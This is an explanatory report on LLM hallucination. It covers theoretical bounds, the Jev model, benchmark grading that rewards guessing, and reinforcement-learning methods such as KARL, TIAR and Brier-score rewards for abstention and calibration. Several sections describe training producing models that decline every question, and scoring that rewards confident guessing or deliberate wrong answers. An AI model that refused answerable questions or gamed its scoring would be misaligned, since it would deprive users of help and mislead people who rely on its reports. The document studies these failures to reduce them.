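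Other proofs concern what a model gives up by avoiding errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) study programs that see examples from an unknown language and have to produce new ones. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as a trade-off between consistency (producing nothing invalid) and breadth (covering the full range of what is valid). For many classes of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples cannot achieve both.

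For instance, suppose the examples are 2, 4, 8 and 16. The hidden rule might be "powers of two" or "even numbers", and 6 is valid only under the second. A program can avoid this risk by writing only powers of two, which are valid under both rules, but if the rule is "even numbers", it will never produce 6, 10, 12 or most other valid numbers.

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that uses a calculator for simple sums like 3 + 8 and a database for a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold. It answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates if the database is correct. This system doesn't contradict their bound, because it isn't calibrated to ordinary text and its δ is large.

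The example disproves the claim that every language system must hallucinate, but it doesn't show that a broad system can avoid hallucinating, because this one can't answer anything outside its database. People use chatbots because they answer questions nobody listed in advance. The proofs don't rule out reducing wrong answers by leaving more questions unanswered, but they also don't establish how favorable that tradeoff can be for a large model in ordinary use.

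### Jev and the guarantee of a fixed list

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that restricts its output in a different way. TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, who worked on the research behind ChatGPT at OpenAI, wrote in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that Jev gives up writing text and "*can't* hallucinate".

A developer sends Jev text or data with one or more questions. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, Jev can choose an option from a list, give a score on a scale or estimate the probability that a statement is true. Willison's *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026) explains that Jev returns numbers instead of text, including a probability for each option. Protos' *Meet Jev, the AI that claims it can’t hallucinate* reports a limit of 255 options and attributes the supposed protection against hallucination to this design rather than to any breakthrough.

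If a developer lists ten real software packages, the restriction guarantees that Jev won't choose one that doesn't exist. The chosen option can still be wrong, as with PackMonitor, which restricts package names in the same way.

Kalai's birthday shows the difference. A developer would have to ask for the month and the day separately, because there are more than 255 possible dates. Every month on the list exists, but if Jev chooses June and the developer's program prints "He was born in June", the user reads a plausible falsehood. Jev would be just as wrong if it gave a high probability to the statement "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July". It matters little to the user whether this is called a hallucination by Jev or an error by the program around it.

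Kalai and colleagues' theory covers this situation as well. For multiple-choice questions with one right option and no way to abstain, they prove that

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*) · opt

*C* is the number of options, and opt is the lowest error rate that any model of the given design could achieve when judging whether answers are valid. With two options, the error rate is at least opt, and this minimum approaches twice opt as the number of options grows. A model whose design can't separate right answers from wrong ones will therefore make errors even when it chooses from a fixed list.

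TypeSafe's model would still make mistakes even if its training fully met its goal. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* describes the goal as being right about 80% of the time when the model assigns a probability of 80%, so about one in five of those answers would be wrong. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* reports that TypeSafe's published list of weaknesses includes unreliable counting and lower accuracy on questions that require several steps.

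In a small independent test, *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026), Jev sorted customers' messages into 77 categories and sometimes chose the wrong one. It was right 97.5% of the time when it reported a confidence of 1.0, and 44% of the time when it reported a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7. Every wrong answer was a valid option from the list, though the test measured how well Jev understood the messages and not whether it knew facts about the world.

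A list of options can also lack the right answer, in which case every choice is wrong. The Tom's Hardware article *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* describes a refund system with the options "refund", "store credit" and "unclear". Jev can abstain by selecting "unclear", but this helps only if it does so in the right cases.

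## Training a model to decline when unsure

Giving a model an "unclear" option, or telling it that it may say "I don't know", does little good if training has rewarded it for always picking an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that training usually does this, because developers build models to do well on tests that give no credit for declining. Several groups have since rewarded "I don't know" directly, which reduces false answers but often reduces correct ones too. In some experiments, the model ended up declining every question.

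### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns zero. A random guess at a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, even though a wrong date is worse than no answer for someone who wants to know it. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model should always guess to maximize its expected score on such a test, whatever it has learned about the answer.

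A model that declines to answer when unsure will score lower on accuracy than an otherwise identical model that guesses. This explains how o4-mini scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA accuracy while giving almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Adding another hallucination test won't change much if a cautious model looks worse on all the others. In the 2026 *Nature* version of their paper, they add that developers also use these scores to choose training data and algorithms, so the incentive to guess affects how developers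 build models as well as how they rank them.

### How large the penalty should be

The remedy they propose is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let *t* be the confidence above which answering should pay. A right answer still earns 1 and declining earns 0, but a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p*, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should decline and score 0.

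| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score, 60% chance of being right | Expected score, 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds. The *Nature* version has 3.)

The best confidence threshold for answering depends on how the answer will be used. Making up the meaning of an acronym is less serious than making up the capacity of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to include the penalty for a wrong answer, as some school and university entrance exams do, so that a model could guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise decline.

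Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on SimpleQA with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

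Stating the rule was not enough by itself. The models declined more often as the stakes rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

### Rewards with three values

A developer can instead build the penalty into reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A common scheme, used in TruthRL (Wei et al., 2025), gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering scores an average of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is better than declining when *p* is above 50%. If declining scores *r* instead of 0, the threshold becomes (1 + *r*)/2.

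In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied *r* while training two small models, Granite-3.3-2B (two billion weights) and Qwen-3-4B (four billion). They used multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a set drawn from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model got right, got wrong or declined.

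| Model | Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | Before training | | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 |
| | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7 |
| | 0 | 50% | 15 | 6 | 78 |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen | Before training | | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
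| | 0 | 50% | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16 |
| | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41 |

With a reward of −0.5 for declining, the threshold is 25%, which is the chance of guessing correctly among four options. Declining therefore never has a higher expected reward than guessing, and neither model declined. With a reward of 0.3, Granite declined every question.

At 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 27.3% to 10.3% and its hallucination rate fell from 79% to 20%, but its right answers also fell by 17 points, so its net score stayed at 38. Qwen lost about one right answer for each wrong one it avoided, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Jha and colleagues tested the models on only about 100 questions, so differences of up to ten points may be due to chance.

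Open-ended mathematics was harder because Granite almost never declined those problems before training, and training can only reinforce replies that the model produces. After training with a reward of −0.25, Granite still never declined. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know", before reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5. The resulting model got 35% of the problems right and 26% wrong, and declined 39%. They point out that it made about half as many errors as the original model, which got 46% right and 54% wrong. However, reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning had produced a model that got 66% right and 34% wrong. Compared with that model, the fine-tuned one's share of wrong answers was 8 percentage points lower, but its share of right answers was 31 points lower.

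### The abstention trap

All these experiments used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of replies to each question. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model gives eight replies to a question. Six are wrong and get a reward of −1 each, and two decline to answer and get 0 each. The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each wrong reply has an advantage of (−1 + 0.75)/0.43, or about −0.58, and each reply that declines has an advantage of about +1.73, so the update makes declining much more likely.

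This would be fine if the model had no chance of answering correctly, but if each attempt had a 10% chance of being right, all six would still be wrong 53% of the time. The training then discourages the model from answering before a right answer can turn up and be reinforced. As the model declines more, it makes fewer attempts, so right answers turn up even less often. Once all eight replies decline, they all get the same reward, so their advantage is zero and learning stops.

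Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the abstention trap in *KARL*. They found that, among the groups that influenced how often the model declined, the most common kind contained only wrong and declining replies. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the +1, 0 and −1 rewards in batches of 64, it quickly began declining every question.

Changing the reward for declining doesn't fix the problem in the example group. When a group contains only two kinds of reply, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between their rewards. Declining gets a normalized score of +1.73 whether its reward is 0, 0.5 or 1, as long as that reward is higher than the one for a wrong answer.

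The KARL method therefore changes the rewards and splits training into two stages. If at least one reply in a group is correct, correct replies earn +1, and wrong or declining replies earn −1. If none is correct, declining earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1. This new rule would still reinforce declining in the example above, so the first stage applies it to only half the questions. For the other half, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so a group with no correct answers has no effect on training. The second stage applies the new rule to every question and turns many of the remaining errors into "I don't know".

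When Gao and colleagues used only the 1-or-0 reward in the first stage, the model stopped declining to answer and never started again, because there were no such replies left to reinforce. With only the new rule, the final model got 36.0% right, compared with 42.7% when they mixed the two.

The training used 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's results on separate questions from the same set.

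| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to decline if unsure | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Three values, as in TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL reduced wrong answers by more than two thirds and slightly increased right ones. It also worked on subjects outside the training set. On biomedical questions, wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5% and right answers rose from 55.8% to 57.7%, while the model declined to answer 32.8%. On TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 27.1% to 8.6%, but right answers also fell by 3.7 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved less. On Natural Questions, its right answers rose from 23.0% to 26.3%, its wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 24.2%, and the share it declined rose from 32.5% to 49.5%.

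The comparison with the untrained model hides the accuracy lost to caution. The same Llama model scored 56.3% when training rewarded only right answers, almost 14 points more than with KARL. That training also raised its score on biomedical questions from 55.8% to 66.0%, although it was trained on general ones, probably because it had become better at recalling facts already in its weights.

Whether KARL beats TruthRL also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. On Natural Questions, KARL scores higher if the penalty is less than 1.5 points. With a penalty of 3 points, TruthRL would score 0.4 per 100 questions and KARL −7.4.

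*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three rewards unchanged and then adjusts the advantage for declining by adding 1 − 2*s*, where *s* is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. If six replies are right and two decline, the advantage for declining drops from −1.73 to −2.73, which discourages needless caution on easy questions. If all six are wrong instead, it rises from +1.73 to +2.73, so TIAR pushes the model harder toward the abstention trap.

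Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of 31 datasets. Many of its questions have no proper answer because they contain a false premise or leave out necessary information. Declining to answer these is useful, but it is a different skill from recognising that the model never learned a particular fact, such as someone's birthday.

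Pan and colleagues present weak evidence that TIAR improves on TruthRL. They don't report how many answers were right, wrong and declined, or how the models did before training. Their main measure, abstention F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined with the share of its refusals that were justified. With Llama, TIAR had a higher F1 than TruthRL on 17 of the 31 datasets, which is hardly better than chance after a single training run. Average accuracy was practically the same, at 72.6% for TIAR and 72.7% for TruthRL. They claim the best F1 in five of six categories, but they seem to count ties and to require a win with only one of the two models. In one of the six categories, a rise from 95.8 to 97.9 apparently reflects one fewer refusal.

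### How a model learns to decline everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain mathematically why a model can get stuck declining even questions that it answers well. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining earns 0. Answering everything averages −0.8 points per question, declining everything averages 0, and answering only the easy half averages 0.3. The last strategy is best, but training changes weights that all the questions share. A general shift towards declining quickly raises the average from −0.8 towards 0, and the model learns to decline the easy questions along with the hard ones.

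Developers usually add a KL divergence term to the training objective to keep the new model close to the original model's behaviour. Che and colleagues show that this term, which should prevent such a drift, fails to do so here. If *a* is the probability that the model answers, the effects of both the reward and the KL term contain the factor *a*(1 − *a*). This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. Both effects therefore shrink together, and a model that has almost stopped answering stays that way. Meanwhile, the average reward has risen towards zero, so the training appears on a chart to be going well.

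The proof requires three conditions: answering everything must lose points on average, the questions must share a limited internal signal, and declining must be a separate action available to the model. The first condition may help explain the results for Granite and Qwen. Granite got 46.8% of the medical questions right when it had to answer all of them. This is below the 50% threshold for a reward of 0, and with that reward it declined 78% of the questions. Qwen got 67.5% right, above even the 65% threshold, and never collapsed. Llama's 38.7% on Natural Questions was also below the 50% threshold for TruthRL's rewards. These results are consistent with the first condition playing a role, but they are only a few cases, and meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a collapse.

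Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions, using a training mixture designed to meet the first condition. They tracked 500 separate questions of a kind the model usually got right. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the facts. In a control run that removed only the rewards for the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A larger model with seven billion weights also stopped answering within ten steps and started again only after more than 6,000 steps, though this was a single run.

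GRPO can also cancel the developer's choice of penalty. If seven of eight replies decline and one answers, that answer has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 3 or 9. The confidence threshold for answering therefore falls to 50%. A developer who intended a threshold of 75% would train the model to answer questions on which it has only a 60% chance of being right.

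Their repair is to stop the model from declining during training. It answers every question and also reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α × *Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight given to being right. The squared term rewards honest confidence. Only when the model is in use does the software compare *c* with a threshold and replace doubtful answers with "I don't know". There is no option to decline in training, so the model can't get stuck on it.

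α has to be more than 1. If α were 0 and the model had a 30% chance of being right, trying to answer correctly and reporting 30% confidence would score 0.79 on average, but answering wrongly on purpose and reporting zero confidence would score 1. With α at 2, the honest attempt scores 1.39 on average, while the deliberate error still scores 1.

With this method, the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model would answer in use rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Che and colleagues used a small added component to read the model's confidence from its internal state, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could express its confidence reliably in words. They tested only one family of models, and only on short questions.

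TruthRL and TIAR reduced hallucination without a collapse, which may seem to contradict the theory. Che and colleagues reply that both methods use a penalty of 1, which GRPO leaves unchanged, and that a model that answered every question may not have lost points on their training data.

### Post-training that adds guesses

Training that never rewards declining can make hallucination worse. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning made models less likely to decline questions that had no answer. It attributes this to rewards that don't discourage overconfident answers, and recommends adding unsolvable artificial maths problems to the training data.

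In the KARL experiments, Gao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only for right answers. The share of Natural Questions it declined fell from 32.5% to zero. Its right answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 44.5% to 63.0%. Llama had declined only 6% of questions before training, and its wrong answers fell, so the training did more harm to the model that had declined more often.

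Fine-tuning on example answers carries a similar risk. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than those that matched what it already knew, and its hallucinations increased in proportion to how many it had learned. The researchers conclude that models get most of their facts from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts better.

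*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites two possible explanations from other research for why fine-tuning on new facts can cause hallucination. One is that a model answers unfamiliar questions the way its fine-tuning examples handled unfamiliar facts, so if the examples always gave a confident answer, it will too. The other is that the names it has just learned become more likely in all its answers, including those where they don't belong.

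The first explanation suggests replacing answers the model doesn't know with "I don't know", as a method called R-Tuning does. Gao and colleagues tried it on Llama with Natural Questions. Wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 18.4%, but right ones also fell, from 38.7% to 24.8%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the original model got 81.7% right. The R-Tuning version declined 87.8% of the questions and got 10.3% right.

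### What declining costs the user

Results like that are the best reason to be wary of this kind of training, because a low error rate is no use to a student if the model refuses questions it could have answered correctly. KARL shows that the loss of correct answers can be much smaller, but its model still declined two in five of the Natural Questions. A developer should therefore compare a cautious model with one trained to answer as well as it can.

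People may also prefer an assistant that always has an answer. Pan and colleagues remark that training on human preferences has made models sound confident at the expense of accuracy. This is plausible, but none of these experiments measured how users react to "I don't know", since they all graded answers against a reference. The reaction probably depends on the situation, since someone trying to remember a film's name may welcome a guess, but someone checking a medicine's dose would presumably rather look it up.

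Long answers pose a more basic problem. A biography with ten independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, has only a 35% chance of being entirely correct. If one error makes the whole biography wrong, a model with a 75% confidence threshold should refuse to write it, even though nine of the ten claims will typically be true. Leaving out the doubtful claims or marking them as uncertain would be much more useful. Kalai and colleagues accept that long answers need to be graded by degree of error, and Gao and colleagues say that their three-way reward is poorly suited to long answers. The success of these methods on short questions is therefore weak evidence that they would make essays more truthful.

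### Have benchmarks adopted penalties?

Kalai and colleagues reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that the vast majority of popular benchmarks still graded answers simply as right or wrong. AA-Omniscience does subtract a point for each wrong answer, but its designers built it specifically to measure this kind of reliability. Kalai and colleagues want penalties for wrong answers in the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench.

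Meanwhile, a developer can apply its own penalty when choosing between versions of a model, but the more cautious version may rank lower on the public leaderboards.

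## Calibration and the model's internal signs of uncertainty

A penalty for wrong answers makes a model more truthful only if there is a way to tell its doubtful answers from its good ones. Developers look for signs of doubt in the confidence a model states, in how well its answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly, and in the numbers inside the network. They have to check whichever sign they use against how often the model is right.

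### Calibration error

A calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. If it gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 60 are right, the gap for that group is zero. The usual measure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

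calibration error = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total number of answers. In the example, the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) squares the gaps before averaging them, so its figures can't be compared with those from the formula above.

A well-calibrated model can still make many errors. If the model learned to report 70% for the first group, its calibration error would drop to zero, but the same 30 answers would still be wrong. Calibration reduces false statements only if low confidence leads to a different reply, such as "I don't know".

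That works only if the confidence also differs between right and wrong answers, which calibration error does not measure. Suppose models C and D each get 700 of 1,000 questions right. Model C reports 70% confidence every time. Model D reports 90% on 500 questions and gets 450 right, and reports 50% on the other 500 and gets 250 right. Both have a calibration error of zero. If the software withholds every answer below 75% confidence, model C answers nothing, while model D still gives 450 right answers and its wrong answers fall from 300 to 50.

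AUROC measures this difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model C scores 0.5, the same as random guessing, and model D scores about 0.74.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) to show that base models are often calibrated. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice questions from part of MMLU, took the model's probabilities for the letters A to D as its confidence, and compared them with how often each choice was right. The two matched closely for the base model but significantly less well after post-training.

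Pretraining and reinforcement learning reward different things. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving either letter the wrong probability, so it does best by assigning 70% to A and 30% to B. If reinforcement learning then gives one point for each right answer, a model that picks A 70% of the time and B 30% scores an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always picks A scores 0.7. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

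After post-training, GPT-4's probabilities were a poorer guide to its errors, but it made fewer errors on TruthfulQA. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on that test, while the post-trained model did much better.

How much calibration suffers depends on the training method. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), the base Mistral-7B model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. DPO also had the worst calibration of the methods compared in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), though further fine-tuning aimed at calibration partly repaired it. Size mattered little for base models, and even those with a billion weights or fewer were well calibrated when they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

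Later models don't show a steady trend. On questions from US medical licensing exams, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when its average confidence was 96%, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar confidence. But in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), the newer GPT-4o's confidence was exactly 100% on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini's was exactly 100% on 45.7%. After a statistical correction, GPT-4o's calibration error was at most 4.8% on every benchmark in that paper.

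A correction can have an even larger effect on stated confidence. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) had models rate texts for qualities such as politeness, then corrected their stated confidence with Platt scaling, which uses labelled examples to fit a curve from stated to corrected confidence. In one set of results, this reduced calibration error from 0.624 to 0.005 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.446 to 0.007 for GPT-5-nano. The models were judging texts, so these results don't show how well they judge their own factual knowledge.

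Platt scaling doesn't change a model's answers. It normally doesn't change their ranking by confidence either, so it doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. A developer without labelled examples can calibrate against a base model instead, as *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) proposes. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which takes a similar approach, warns that better calibration may make users trust answers that are still wrong.

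### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can also train a model to state its confidence accurately in the first place. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and rewarded it with

*Y* − (*q* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is called the Brier score. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, claiming 100% confidence earns an average of 0.40, claiming 90% earns 0.45 and claiming 70% earns 0.49. No other claim earns more than the honest one.

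A model that reports its true probability *p* of being right scores *p*² on average, so it also scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty doesn't guarantee this. With that penalty, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is given with 50% confidence would average about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds one point.

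However, the reward is weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from zero to 10% adds only 0.01 to the average reward, compared with 0.1 when the reward is one point for a right answer. Che and colleagues' similar reward gives more weight to being right, which reduces this problem.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question, including both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and neither for the rest. The model could therefore learn to notice missing evidence, but this setup is not a closed-book test. They also tested how well the training transferred to six other sets of questions, which included the closed-book tests TriviaQA and SimpleQA as well as mathematics and science.

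| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

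The model trained only for correct answers had a calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA, the same as a model that gave 100% confidence every time and got 37% of the questions wrong. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The new reward raised the AUROC to 0.69 and reduced the calibration error to 0.03, while accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. Almost 38% of the answers were still wrong, because the experiment trained the model to report its uncertainty but not to withhold uncertain answers.

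The new model also wrote more, averaging 249 tokens per question instead of 92, because it discussed its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues prompted it to skip this discussion, it averaged 113 tokens and its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Prompting the ordinary model to discuss its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

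Training on mathematics similarly reduced the calibration error, from 0.26 to 0.10, and left accuracy almost unchanged. First fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

### Agreement among repeated answers

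A model's answers can reveal uncertainty without stating it. If a model gives ten different birthdays for the same person when asked ten times, it probably hasn't learned the date. But the same date can be written in different ways, so software that checks for this has to compare the meanings of the answers.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, takes three steps to calculate. The software first samples several answers to a question. A second model then checks whether the answers in each pair imply each other, and the software groups those that do. The software then calculates the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. For ten answers, the entropy ranges from zero, when they all have the same meaning, to 3.3 bits, when they all differ, as ten different birthdays would.

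*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) includes an example in which a model gives ten answers when asked to name an oil producer that is a close ally of the United States. Five answers are Saudi Arabia, and the others are Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq. Counting the answers gives an entropy of about 2.2 bits. The paper instead weights each answer by its token probabilities, which gives Saudi Arabia 89% of the total and lowers the entropy to about 0.75 bits. This seems to count Saudi Arabia's higher probability twice, once in how often it appears and again in the weight of each appearance. The model gave Saudi Arabia a probability of 58%, close to its share of the ten answers, so 0.75 bits probably understates the uncertainty.

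Later methods refine the comparison. Kernel language entropy uses degrees of similarity instead of strict groups, so two nearly equivalent answers count as a smaller disagreement than two unrelated ones. Semantic density combines differences in meaning with the probability of each answer.

Vipulanandan and colleagues adjust the probability of each answer according to how much it would change under small disturbances, using a calculation borrowed from quantum physics. In explaining their oil example, they write that the adjustment raises the probability of the answer "Saudi Arabia", but it falls from 88.8% to 85.9%. They also report that the adjustment lowers the entropy, but only because they switch to a different entropy formula. When the new formula is used both before and after, the entropy rises from 0.10 to 0.13. The method may still detect errors well, but this example doesn't explain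 why.

Their experiments are more useful, because they also test whether detection still works in quantized models. They ran 116 comparisons on eight models with 1 to 13 billion weights, using four question sets and 16-, 8- or 4-bit precision. Their method generally matched or beat the alternatives at all three precisions. With fewer bits, it became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, while standard semantic entropy declined more, especially on TriviaQA and SQuAD.

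However, the tests of full-sentence answers used three Llama models at 16-bit precision and added two Mistral models at 8-bit and 4-bit, so the overall win rates can't isolate the effect of precision. The results suggest that quantization doesn't destroy the signal in fairly small models, but they don't show how much of it a large commercial model would lose.

Most of the added computation comes from repeated sampling. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, not counting the second model's comparison of them. The quantum-inspired adjustment adds only 6 to 10 milliseconds per question on a GPU, after up to a minute of preparation. It also needs token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. A simpler version of semantic entropy, which counts the answers in each group, doesn't need them.

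### Signals inside the network

Reading the network directly can avoid the repeated sampling. As a model writes, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that learns to estimate from these numbers whether an answer is right. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Developers choose the weights using a set of answers labelled right or wrong.

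*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses probes to detect invented entities, such as names. The training data consists of a model's long answers, with each entity labeled as supported or hallucinated, and short answers from TriviaQA. The probe can then score each new entity as the model writes it. Entities suit this approach because they have a clear beginning and end, whereas software often can't identify a claim until the sentence is complete. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports that this is better at finding complex patterns in the activations.

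A low calibration error alone doesn't show that a probe has found a sign of error. Damani and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer of the model rewarded only for right answers. On HotpotQA, it reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.10, but its AUROC was only 0.55, barely better than chance. Its average Brier penalty was 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 that a program would have got by ignoring the activations and reporting 63% confidence on every question. This was one simple probe on one layer, so other probes may do much better.

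Anthropic's 2025 research on Claude 3.5 Haiku identified a more specific signal in the model's features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. Some features were active by default and led the model to say it couldn't answer. When a question mentioned a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppressed the default ones and the model answered. With the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the default features stayed active and the model said it didn't know.

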